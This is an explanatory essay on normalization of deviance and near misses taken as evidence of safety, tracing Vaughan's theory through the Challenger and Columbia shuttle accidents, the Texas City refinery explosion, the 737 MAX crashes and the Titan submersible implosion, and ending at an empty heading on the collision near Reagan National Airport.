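# Normalization of deviance and near misses mistaken for evidence of safety

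## What the terms mean and where the idea came from

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to accept as normal a condition or practice that its own standards once ruled out. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she tried to explain why the US space agency NASA kept launching the space shuttle even though the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, repeatedly came back damaged. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the seven people aboard the shuttle Challenger died.

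When a dangerous system shows a fault and no disaster follows, people can conclude that the system is safer than they thought, because it withstood the fault, or more dangerous, because the fault should not have appeared. The physicist Feynman drew the second conclusion in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. He wrote that damage to the seals "was not something from which safety can be inferred." He made an exception for faults that people completely understand. Without that understanding, the next flight could depart further from the design than the last. But the engineers who accepted the damage thought they did understand it.

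### Basic terms

An anomaly is an observation that differs from what should happen under the design or the rules. If a refrigerator used to switch itself off but now hums all night, the constant hum is an anomaly, whether or not the refrigerator is about to break down.

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. For example, a driver looks down at a phone, crosses the center line and meets no oncoming car. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) makes chance part of the definition. The 2025 paper *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* uses the term more loosely, defining near-miss errors as unintentional, potentially preventable deviations with neutral outcomes. By that definition, a pharmacist who catches a wrong label at the final check has also had a near miss, even though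 the check worked as intended. The pharmacist's catch gives some reason to trust the check, but the driver avoided a crash only because the road was empty, which is no reason to trust the driver.

People can also interpret the same near miss differently. A driver who thinks "I corrected in time" sees a disaster that did not happen, which is a resilient reading. The reading is vulnerable if the driver instead thinks "there could have been a truck" and sees a disaster that almost happened.

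The safety margin is the distance between how people operate a system and the point at which it fails. A shelf that carries twenty kilograms and would break under sixty has a wide margin. NASA officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a seal had eroded only a third as deep as the cut that made one fail in a test. Feynman objected, using the example of a bridge designed to bear three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge may still be standing, but in Feynman's view it had no safety factor at all, because the beam should not have cracked under that load.

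Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. People show it when they conclude that a friend knows how much he can safely drink before driving because he got home unharmed. In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, students and NASA staff and contractors gave similar ratings to a project manager whose decisions led to a near miss and to one whose decisions led to success. Hindsight bias is seeing an outcome as more foreseeable than it was after learning what happened. After a ceiling collapses, for example, the people in the house remember the stain on it as more worrying than it seemed at the time. Hindsight bias is also the basis of a serious objection to explaining accidents by normalization at all.

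A track record is the count of past operations and their outcomes, used as evidence about future ones, such as a motorist's thirty years without a crash. Production pressure is pressure from schedule, cost or competition to keep operating. A courier with ten deliveries left is under this pressure to keep driving on a tire that looks soft. The burden of proof is the duty to show either that an operation is safe before it goes ahead or that it is unsafe before it is stopped. A car owner who tells the mechanic "prove to me that it will break" puts the burden on the person who wants the car off the road.

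### What Vaughan meant by it

Vaughan used the term more narrowly than most people do. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) explained what she meant by "normalized". The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters at first took the damage as a signal of potential danger. After analysis, they reinterpreted it in official decisions as "acceptable and non-deviant". The deviance was first in the hardware, which had departed from its designers' predictions. The engineers and managers dealt with that departure in scheduled reviews, with charts and signatures.

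Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, described a sequence of decisions that repeated launch after launch. Inspection found an anomaly. Engineers identified it as a possible danger, analyzed it, and redefined it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and a successful flight made that standard a precedent for the next decision. Vaughan regarded the first acceptance as the critical one, because the group had expected no damage, found some, and accepted it. Each later step was small and looked correct on its own, and the participants did not see that the steps all went in the same direction.

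She attributes this blindness partly to how the warnings arrived. Some signals were mixed, with a damaged seal followed by a repair and then several clean flights. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that the signals were routine. Outsiders looking back saw damage on every flight as mounting danger, while the engineers took it to mean that the joint was behaving as they had predicted.

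Vaughan had studied corporate crime and chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct, relying on the commission's finding that managers had violated rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all three actions followed NASA's rules. Commission members had, for example, taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception to a rule after an extra review. These findings led Vaughan to abandon her hypothesis and start again.

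That finding makes the word "deviance" puzzling, since people who follow the rules are not obviously deviating from anything. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that Vaughan told an interviewer that behavior outsiders see as "objectively deviant" can become normal to insiders. But the group's own earlier standard is a better basis for judging deviance than an outsider's, because outsiders usually arrive after the accident. NASA had such a standard, since the design did not allow for eroded seals. Others can check a claim of normalization of deviance if the investigator can produce a standard from the time and trace how it changed. The term is closer to a reproach when the investigator supplies the standard afterwards.

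### Negligence, gambling and complacency

Short definitions of the term are better known than Vaughan's long book. A text from her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes a cultural drift in which "not okay" slowly becomes "okay". Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) uses almost the same words for the habits of a person driving a car, which involve no group or official decision. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), on a US government patient-safety site, summarizes the idea as a culture that "minimized, explained away, or out-and-out dismissed" unwelcome test results, which sounds like carelessness or worse. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26) describes deviations from "safety protocols", although it also reports that NASA consistently followed its decision-making structure.

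Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, as when a garage never checks a customer's brakes. Normalization of deviance can happen even when people follow procedure. A garage might measure the brakes every month, record the wear, note that it is only slightly worse than last month's, and sign the car out. If it keeps raising the limit to accommodate the wear, it has normalized it. Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments that recommended flying. The distinction matters because punishment and stricter enforcement may work on people who neglect the rules, but they do little where people already comply. Vaughan argued that dismissing or moving the NASA staff would not prevent another accident, since their successors would face the same forces.

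Feynman compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison because a gambler knowingly takes a risk for a prize, whereas analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced the engineers that it was safe to fly. She pointed out that every launch had a morning and an afternoon window. For Challenger, the afternoon forecast was 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit, while the morning was colder than at any previous launch, so managers who thought it unsafe to launch could have waited a few hours. This is good evidence that they sincerely believed the launch was safe, though it does not make the belief reasonable. Feynman and Vaughan disagree less about the managers' sincerity than her criticism suggests. He used the comparison to argue that one safe shot is little comfort for the next, and he wrote that officials "fooled themselves", which implies that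 they believed the flights were safe.

Complacency, meaning that people have stopped worrying, also describes the engineers poorly. Vaughan reports that their stomachs tightened as the countdown ended and that the religious among them prayed before every launch. They were also willing to stop a launch. NASA delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times. The engineers were confident because they had followed every rule and so believed they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan does attribute something like complacency to NASA's top administrators, who she says took success for granted. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action, as when a household ignores a smoke detector because toast sets it off. It differs from normalization of deviance because nobody in the household has reviewed the alarm and decided that it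 is acceptable.

An organization can contain all of these categories at once. Vaughan wrote that normalization helps explain misconduct where it does occur, because it hides from people the harm they are doing. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read her manuscript and objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because an explanation based on conformity does not easily account for someone who saw the danger and said so, and it can make a decision look inevitable when those present might have made another.

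### From Turner to Dekker

The British sociologist Barry Turner described the slow build-up to disasters two decades before Vaughan's book appeared. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three major disasters and found common features, including rigid beliefs within institutions and neglect of complaints from outside. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner set out a sequence of stages. It begins with shared beliefs about hazards and the precautions that go with them. During the next stage, which Turner called the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. An incident then exposes these events, and the disaster follows. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs.

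Turner limited the incubation period before a disaster to discrepant events that people either do not perceive or misperceive, according to a passage quoted in the scholarly retrospective *Barry Turner*. NASA's case involved only misperception, because everyone concerned knew about the damaged seals but misjudged what the damage meant. Better detection would therefore not have been enough. Vaughan credited Turner with discovering that disasters have long gestation periods and called this his "true intellectual breakthrough".

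Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where events follow one another too quickly for operators to step in. In such systems small failures will eventually combine into an accident, however good the safety devices are. "Normal" here means inherent in the system, not that people have grown used to a fault. Perrow thought most accidents had a different cause, a major failure that someone could have prevented. For the remaining cases his theory is still a rival to Vaughan's, because it requires no history of tolerated warnings. In the 1997 edition of Turner's book, Turner and Nick Pidgeon objected that complexity and coupling are hard to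 apply in analysis and probably not independent of each other.

Vaughan's 1996 book covered the kind of long time span that Turner had described and added a detailed record of individual decisions. She found three causes acting together. The first was a shared belief, produced by the work group, that the risk was acceptable. The second was what she called a culture of production, in which trading safety against cost and schedule was a normal part of engineering. The third was structural secrecy, the way an organization's layers hide the seriousness of a problem even when nobody conceals anything. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. In *System Effects*, she later applied the same explanation to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and added that a long incubation period at least gives people more opportunities to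 intervene.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker gave the pattern a more general name in *Drift into Failure* (2011). In drift, everyday practice moves slowly toward the point of failure, in steps that each look small. This can happen without any official decision to accept an anomaly, so drift is a broader idea than Vaughan's and harder to document. In another passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, Dekker lists drift and normalization of deviance together as versions of disaster incubation. The grouping fits the shape of the process but leaves out how much the people involved can see as it happens.

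### The kinds of evidence

Accident inquiries can compel testimony and documents, but Perrow called them "left censored" because they examine systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. Vaughan's archival study has some of the same weakness. In ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she calls it a retrospective analysis, unlike her later fieldwork in air traffic control. Probability theory can be used to calculate exactly how much a run of successes should count, given assumptions that are often hard to check. Experimenters can isolate a cause, but usually by asking people about imaginary decisions with little at stake. Company and agency statistics cover many more operations but depend on what people chose to report. Researchers who watch everyday work see shortcuts directly but seldom see the disaster that would show whether one mattered. Market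 history includes long series of prices but few crises. The record of AI incidents is short, and much of it comes from the companies that built the systems.

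## Challenger and Columbia in the inquiry reports and archives

### How the booster joint worked

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a tongue on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, and two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick closed the gap. Putty kept the flame away from the rubber. When the booster ignited, gas pressure pushed the putty against the air behind it, and the compressed air drove the primary O-ring into the gap to seal it. The secondary O-ring served as a backup.

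In practice the joint opened when it should have closed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the discovery of this problem to a 1977 test in which engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure. The steel parts bent away from each other by as much as 0.052 inch, which loosened the rings when they had to seal. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a 1979 memo he drafted for his branch chief called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the memo.

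Erosion meant hot gas had eaten away part of a ring. In the milder form, the ring had already sealed, and a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty burned a groove in it. Blow-by meant gas had leaked past the ring before it sealed, leaving soot in the grease behind it. Blow-by was more dangerous because the ring was losing rubber while it was still moving into place, which Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly called "a race". The secondary ring could help only if the primary failed early. Thiokol estimated that the secondary would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

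### From the first erosion to January 1986

NASA's designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. The table lists the main findings from the boosters NASA recovered from the sea. It includes the nozzle joint, which connected the booster's case to its exhaust nozzle and had a similar pair of rings.

| Flight | Launch | Damage | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 (2nd) | November 1981 | 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | No mention in the next flight's readiness reviews |
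| 41-B (10th) | February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Acceptance of some erosion on the next flight |
| 51-C (15th) | January 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints at 53°F; first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-B (17th) | April 1985 | A nozzle primary ring that never sealed and eroded 0.171 inch; erosion of the secondary behind it | A formal launch constraint, then waivers for six flights in a row |
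| 61-A (22nd) | October 1985 | Nozzle erosion; blow-by in two field joints | No mention in the next flight's top-level review |
| 61-C (24th) | January 12, 1986 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | No mention of O-rings in Challenger's readiness reviews |

The Commission recorded O-ring damage or heat marks on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen. The boosters from one early flight sank, so nobody knows their condition.

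Part of the increase in O-ring damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they would hold. Putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let in the jets of hot gas that burned the rings. As the pressure went up, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA officials testified that they knew about this effect. They kept the higher pressure because it showed that each ring could seal, which gave them some reason to tolerate more erosion.

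The managers' treatment of the secondary ring is harder to defend. In December 1982 Marshall removed the joint from the list of parts with a working backup, because the secondary might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Yet several managers told the Commission that they still expected the secondary to work unless the parts fitted unusually badly. In February 1985 they again cited "redundancy" as a reason to fly.

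### One decision becomes the next baseline

The tenth flight began a full round of Vaughan's cycle: a signal of potential danger, an official acknowledgement, a review, an official acceptance of the risk, and another launch. After it landed, workers found about an inch of charring on a field-joint O-ring. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began to track the problem, which it had not done after the second flight.

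In the review, Thiokol calculated that a jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch. It also cited a laboratory test in which a ring with a 0.095-inch cut, about five percent deeper, had held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. A Marshall engineer called Thiokol's plan for resolving the problem "very weak". The chief engineer of another booster contractor warned that if a jet burned through the primary ring, it would strike the secondary in the same way. On March 30, 1984, senior officials nevertheless approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The shuttle flew a week later and came back with more erosion.

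Engineers had expected no erosion before this cycle, but afterwards they could describe any erosion below 0.090 inch as within experience. When gas leaked past two primary O-rings in the field joints on the cold flight of January 1985, the chart shown to headquarters listed the risk as acceptable and cited the March 1984 review. Officials had based that earlier decision on shallow charring of a ring that had sealed, but were now applying it to rings that had sealed late.

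Three months later, a ring in the nozzle joint eroded to nearly twice the calculated maximum depth. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and this one never had. He blamed the low pressure used in its leak check, which he had since raised. The explanation was reasonable, but it showed that the calculation had left out a way for the joint to fail. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why this had not made him doubt the same calculation for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the field joints' leak checks already used the higher pressure.

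### Vaughan's three causes in the record

The first cause Vaughan identified was the work group's shared belief that the risk was acceptable. She called the process behind this belief the production of culture. Some of the best evidence comes from Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the final launch and later became her critic. He had largely shared the group's belief until 1985. In July of that year, he wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been "to fly without fear of failure" while tests continued. He also told the Commission that the rings' performance in the first 0.17 seconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly.

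Her second cause, the culture of production, covers the everyday demands of cost and schedule, which delayed the repair without anyone having to decide that schedule mattered more than lives. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was cheapest, although the company ranked last of four on design and development. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the team trying to fix the seals. Colleagues had other work, and the team was producing more paperwork than engineering data. Two months later Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the seals. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

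Structural secrecy, the third cause, shows in the readiness reviews, which went from the contractor up through three levels of NASA management. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis at Marshall warned about cold weather, but the version that reached headquarters was one page long and did not mention temperature. The top two levels of management did not know about Mulloy's launch constraint or his waivers. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program at the second level, later found that the booster office had not counted erosion as an anomaly in what it sent him, so the anomaly reports he should have received did not exist.

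However, secrecy cannot explain everything. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers gave NASA headquarters a full history of the erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission concluded that this briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. At least some people at headquarters therefore knew the history and accepted the same conclusion as the engineers.

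### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. The Rogers Commission used testimony to reconstruct a telephone conference that began at 8:45 that evening between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would stiffen the rubber and slow the primary ring, perhaps until it was too late for the secondary to help. He compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In Thiokol's tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature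 on any earlier flight.

Someone on the line pointed out that the October flight also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint, but he could not quantify the effect of temperature. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The managers compared only the flights with damage. When the Commission added the undamaged ones, it found damaged field joints on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty warmer ones.

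George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He recalled saying that such a rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers then made the decision, and at about eleven o'clock Thiokol told NASA that it recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

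Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. The reversal mattered because nobody knew how the joint would behave well below 53°F. That ignorance was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to prove the launch safe, but a reason to go ahead if it had to prove the launch unsafe. Earlier decisions had already shifted part of the burden. Mulloy defended the launch with a justification that NASA had accepted in 1982, so the engineers had to overturn a position under which the shuttle had been flying for years.

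### A known danger or an accepted one

The Commission put most of the blame on managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the charge that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

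Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, also held that people had recognized the danger and that managers had overridden them. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had warned in writing that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, McDonald told NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified temperature range. He believed the lower limit was 40°F, and the joint that failed was at about 31°F.

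The record from the second half of 1985 strongly supports this account. Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. Boisjoly testified that on the night before the launch, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. Shortly afterwards, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather in the booster recovery area but did not mention the two-hour argument about O-rings. The officials in charge of the launch did not learn of Thiokol's objections beforehand, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown had he known.

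Other evidence fits Vaughan's account better. Boisjoly's memo asked for a full-time team to fix the joint but did not ask NASA to stop flying. Ebeling admitted that he had voiced his doubts "not to the right people". When McDonald remarked during the conference that the secondary ring was in position to seal, Hardy took it as an argument for launching. Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich because the issue belonged to his own level of management and broke no launch rule, which is the kind of conformity Vaughan describes. The transcript also shows the Commission struggling with NASA's language, as it had with "waive". When Mulloy said that a launch constraint was a problem managers had to "address" at the next review, the chairman, William Rogers, asked whether he meant "think about it".

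Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years when erosion was becoming acceptable, since the engineers who measured it also recommended flying. It is weaker for the night before the launch, when the engineers said openly that the cold was outside what they had accepted. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so four managers in Utah could have prevented the launch by keeping to their original recommendation against it. This weakens Vaughan's view, reported by Newswise, that the launch was "an inevitable mistake".

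### Foam before Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam from the shuttle's fuel tank broke a hole in Columbia's left wing during launch, and the orbiter broke apart on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The foam kept ice from forming on the tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, and the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles had to withstand only trivial impacts. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

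NASA at first treated large foam losses as "in-flight anomalies", which someone had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. But managers did not always address the cause before closing an anomaly. In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the orbiter joined the tank. Managers closed the anomaly after workers repaired the orbiter's tiles, and there is no record that anyone corrected the foam. By 1990 managers were describing damage from foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 one NASA office called a loss from the ramp an "accepted risk", while another called the same loss "not a safety-of-flight issue".

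NASA officially defined an accepted risk as one that it understood and thought unlikely to recur. But foam loss recurred constantly, and the Board found that NASA did not fully understand what caused it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

The most serious warning came in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap struck the orbiter Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna, and the commander later said that without the plate the heat might have burned through. NASA switched to a better nose-cap material but did little to make the orbiter more resistant to debris.

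On October 7, 2002, a 12-inch piece of the bipod ramp broke off during a launch of Atlantis and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as the agency had classified every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. Program managers instead assigned the tank office to study the cause. They set a deadline after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following launch, which was Columbia's.

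At the readiness review on October 31, the tank manager argued that foam had never been a "safety of flight" issue and that another loss was no more likely than before. The Board pointed out that this also meant it was no less likely. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area, but the Board counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable images, or about one in ten. Linda Ham, who would lead the management team for Columbia's flight, attended the review and did not question the argument. In a January email, she wrote, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

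NASA had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which meant ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many employees said there was, and the Board agreed with the employees. The Board said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" the foam decision.

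### The requests for images

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and the foam struck its wing about 82 seconds later. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to seek military pictures of the wing in orbit. This was the first of three such requests from NASA engineers and managers. Shuttle managers ultimately declined to ask the military for the pictures.

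By that Friday afternoon, before any analysis had started, program managers had said that the strike posed no safety problem. Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, which earlier tests had checked against debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Engineers regarded the model as cautious because it had overestimated damage in those small tests, but that was weak evidence of how it would perform for a piece of that size. Pictures could have let them observe the damage instead of estimating it. After the 1988 strike, Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect Atlantis with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm on this flight, which made pictures from outside sources more important.

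The Board found that most of Ham's questions about the strike concerned its implications for the next launch. Managers who regarded foam as a repair problem naturally asked how long the repairs would take. Vaughan recounts that even after the accident, program manager Ron Dittemore held up a similar piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

### How far the parallel holds

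Sally Ride, who served on both panels, remarked on "echoes" of Challenger. Vaughan (2003) presented the comparison to the Board that April in *The Columbia Accident*, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that develops it. The Board's agreement with her theory therefore does not independently confirm it. The Board's count of foam losses and the launch documents are better evidence, because readers can check them without accepting her interpretation.

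Those documents show the same basic pattern in both cases. The design did not allow for the damage, NASA recorded it repeatedly, and managers used earlier safe landings to justify the next launch. But the O-ring engineers had a calculation and laboratory tests to support their limit, even if the margin was thin, while the Board found that managers approved the flights after October 2002 "with no engineering analysis". Vaughan's main finding about Challenger was that people had followed the rules, whereas the Board found that NASA had "not followed its own rules and requirements" on foam. NASA also broke with its own practice when it decided not to classify the October strike as an anomaly.

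Some of the foam history looks more like forgetting than acceptance. NASA failed to notice two of the foam losses from the bipod ramp until the Board asked it to search old pictures. The Board also blamed a lack of institutional memory for the different responses to the 1988 and 2003 strikes. The engineers' positions differed too, because Thiokol's engineers were trying to stop a launch they thought was dangerous, while Columbia's were asking for a picture to find out whether there was any danger.

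## Tolerated warnings before accidents in other industries

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot from a vent stack and evaporated, and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) includes computer records of 19 startups of the tower over five years, ending with the fatal one.

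The written procedure required operators to fill the tower until the level gauge read 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet of liquid. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. In 15 of the 19 startups the liquid rose above that span, where operators could not tell how much the tower held, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The high-level alarm went off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times. Only one startup stayed within both the gauge's range and the pressure limits.

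The operators overfilled the tower because the level swung widely during startups, and a level that fell too low could damage the furnace that heated the liquid. Their training had not covered the danger of too much liquid. Experienced operators taught newer ones to do the same. Managers could have seen the pattern in the computer records, but engineers and supervisors told investigators that they were unaware of it. BP had a program for reporting operation outside safe limits, but nobody had set a limit for the level in this tower or switched on the program's reports to managers.

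Earlier incidents at the vent stack had also been warnings. The tower's relief valves emptied into a drum with an open stack, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off escaping vapor. The Board documented eight serious incidents at this drum between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and in six a cloud of flammable vapor formed at or near the ground and could have exploded if ignited. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, and BP investigated only three of the eight. In one of the incidents, in February 1994, operators had overfilled another tower in the same unit while relying on a faulty gauge.

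On the day of the explosion, the valve that let liquid out of the tower stayed shut because two operators misunderstood each other about which storage tanks were full. The gauge reading fell from 97 to 78 percent while the liquid climbed to 158 feet, and a separate alarm that should have sounded at about eight feet did not. A diesel pickup was idling about 25 feet from the drum, and contractors were working in trailers as close as 121 feet. In the earlier startups, crews had brought high levels back down while liquid was leaving the tower, so those startups were no evidence that it was safe to fill the tower with the outlet closed. BP was also reassured by the refinery's low personal injury rate, which the Board considered a misleading guide to the risk of an explosion.

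### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that it was pointing too high. The software relied on only one sensor at a time. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, helped by a third pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail and flew to Jakarta by hand.

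Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain's logbook entry listed some of the cockpit warnings but didn't mention that the crew had saved the flight by switching off the motor that moves the plane's stabilizer. Mechanics worked on the listed problems. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same plane as Lion Air Flight 610. They countered the software's nose-down commands more than 20 times but didn't switch off the motor, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

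Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that a crew would recognize a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic".

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for a tail motor that runs by itself. The order did not name MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a software correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the correction, judging that informed pilots could contain the danger until then. The best evidence on whether they could came from the two Lion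 Air flights, where one crew had coped with help from an extra pilot and the other had crashed.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX gave false readings just after takeoff. This crew knew about the procedure and switched off the motor, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. Regulators grounded the fleet within days.

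### Titan

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fiber hull. The submersible imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing five people (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). One of them was Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive.

People aboard Titan had heard warning noises from its hull before the accident. On a 2019 test dive with the first hull, Karl Stanley, who ran his own submersible business, heard cracking and wrote to Rush that part of the hull was breaking down. OceanGate later found a crack and replaced the hull. The BBC reported that the new hull completed 13 dives to the Titanic in the two years before the accident. On one of them in 2022, Dive 80, passengers heard a loud bang as the submersible came up. Rush said that Titan had shifted in its frame,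 but sensor data later showed that the layers of carbon fiber had begun to separate.

An official testified at the Coast Guard's hearing that the hull responded differently to strain on dives after the bang, according to WOKV. OceanGate had the data, but the Coast Guard found that the company's methods of analysis failed to reveal the change, and that Rush ordered no further investigation before the next dive or during the long break before the 2023 season. *Coast Guard investigation reveals OceanGate Titan tragedy was entirely preventable* quotes the finding that this was "a grave oversight".

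The difference on the last dive is harder to identify because investigators could not determine where the hull failed. gCaptain reports that the likely places are the glued joint at the front and the carbon fiber near it. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had left Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter and had done no preventive maintenance before the fatal mission, according to The Jerusalem Post. The 13 earlier dives were poor evidence that the hull would survive another, because each could have weakened it further.

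### The collision near Reagan National Airport

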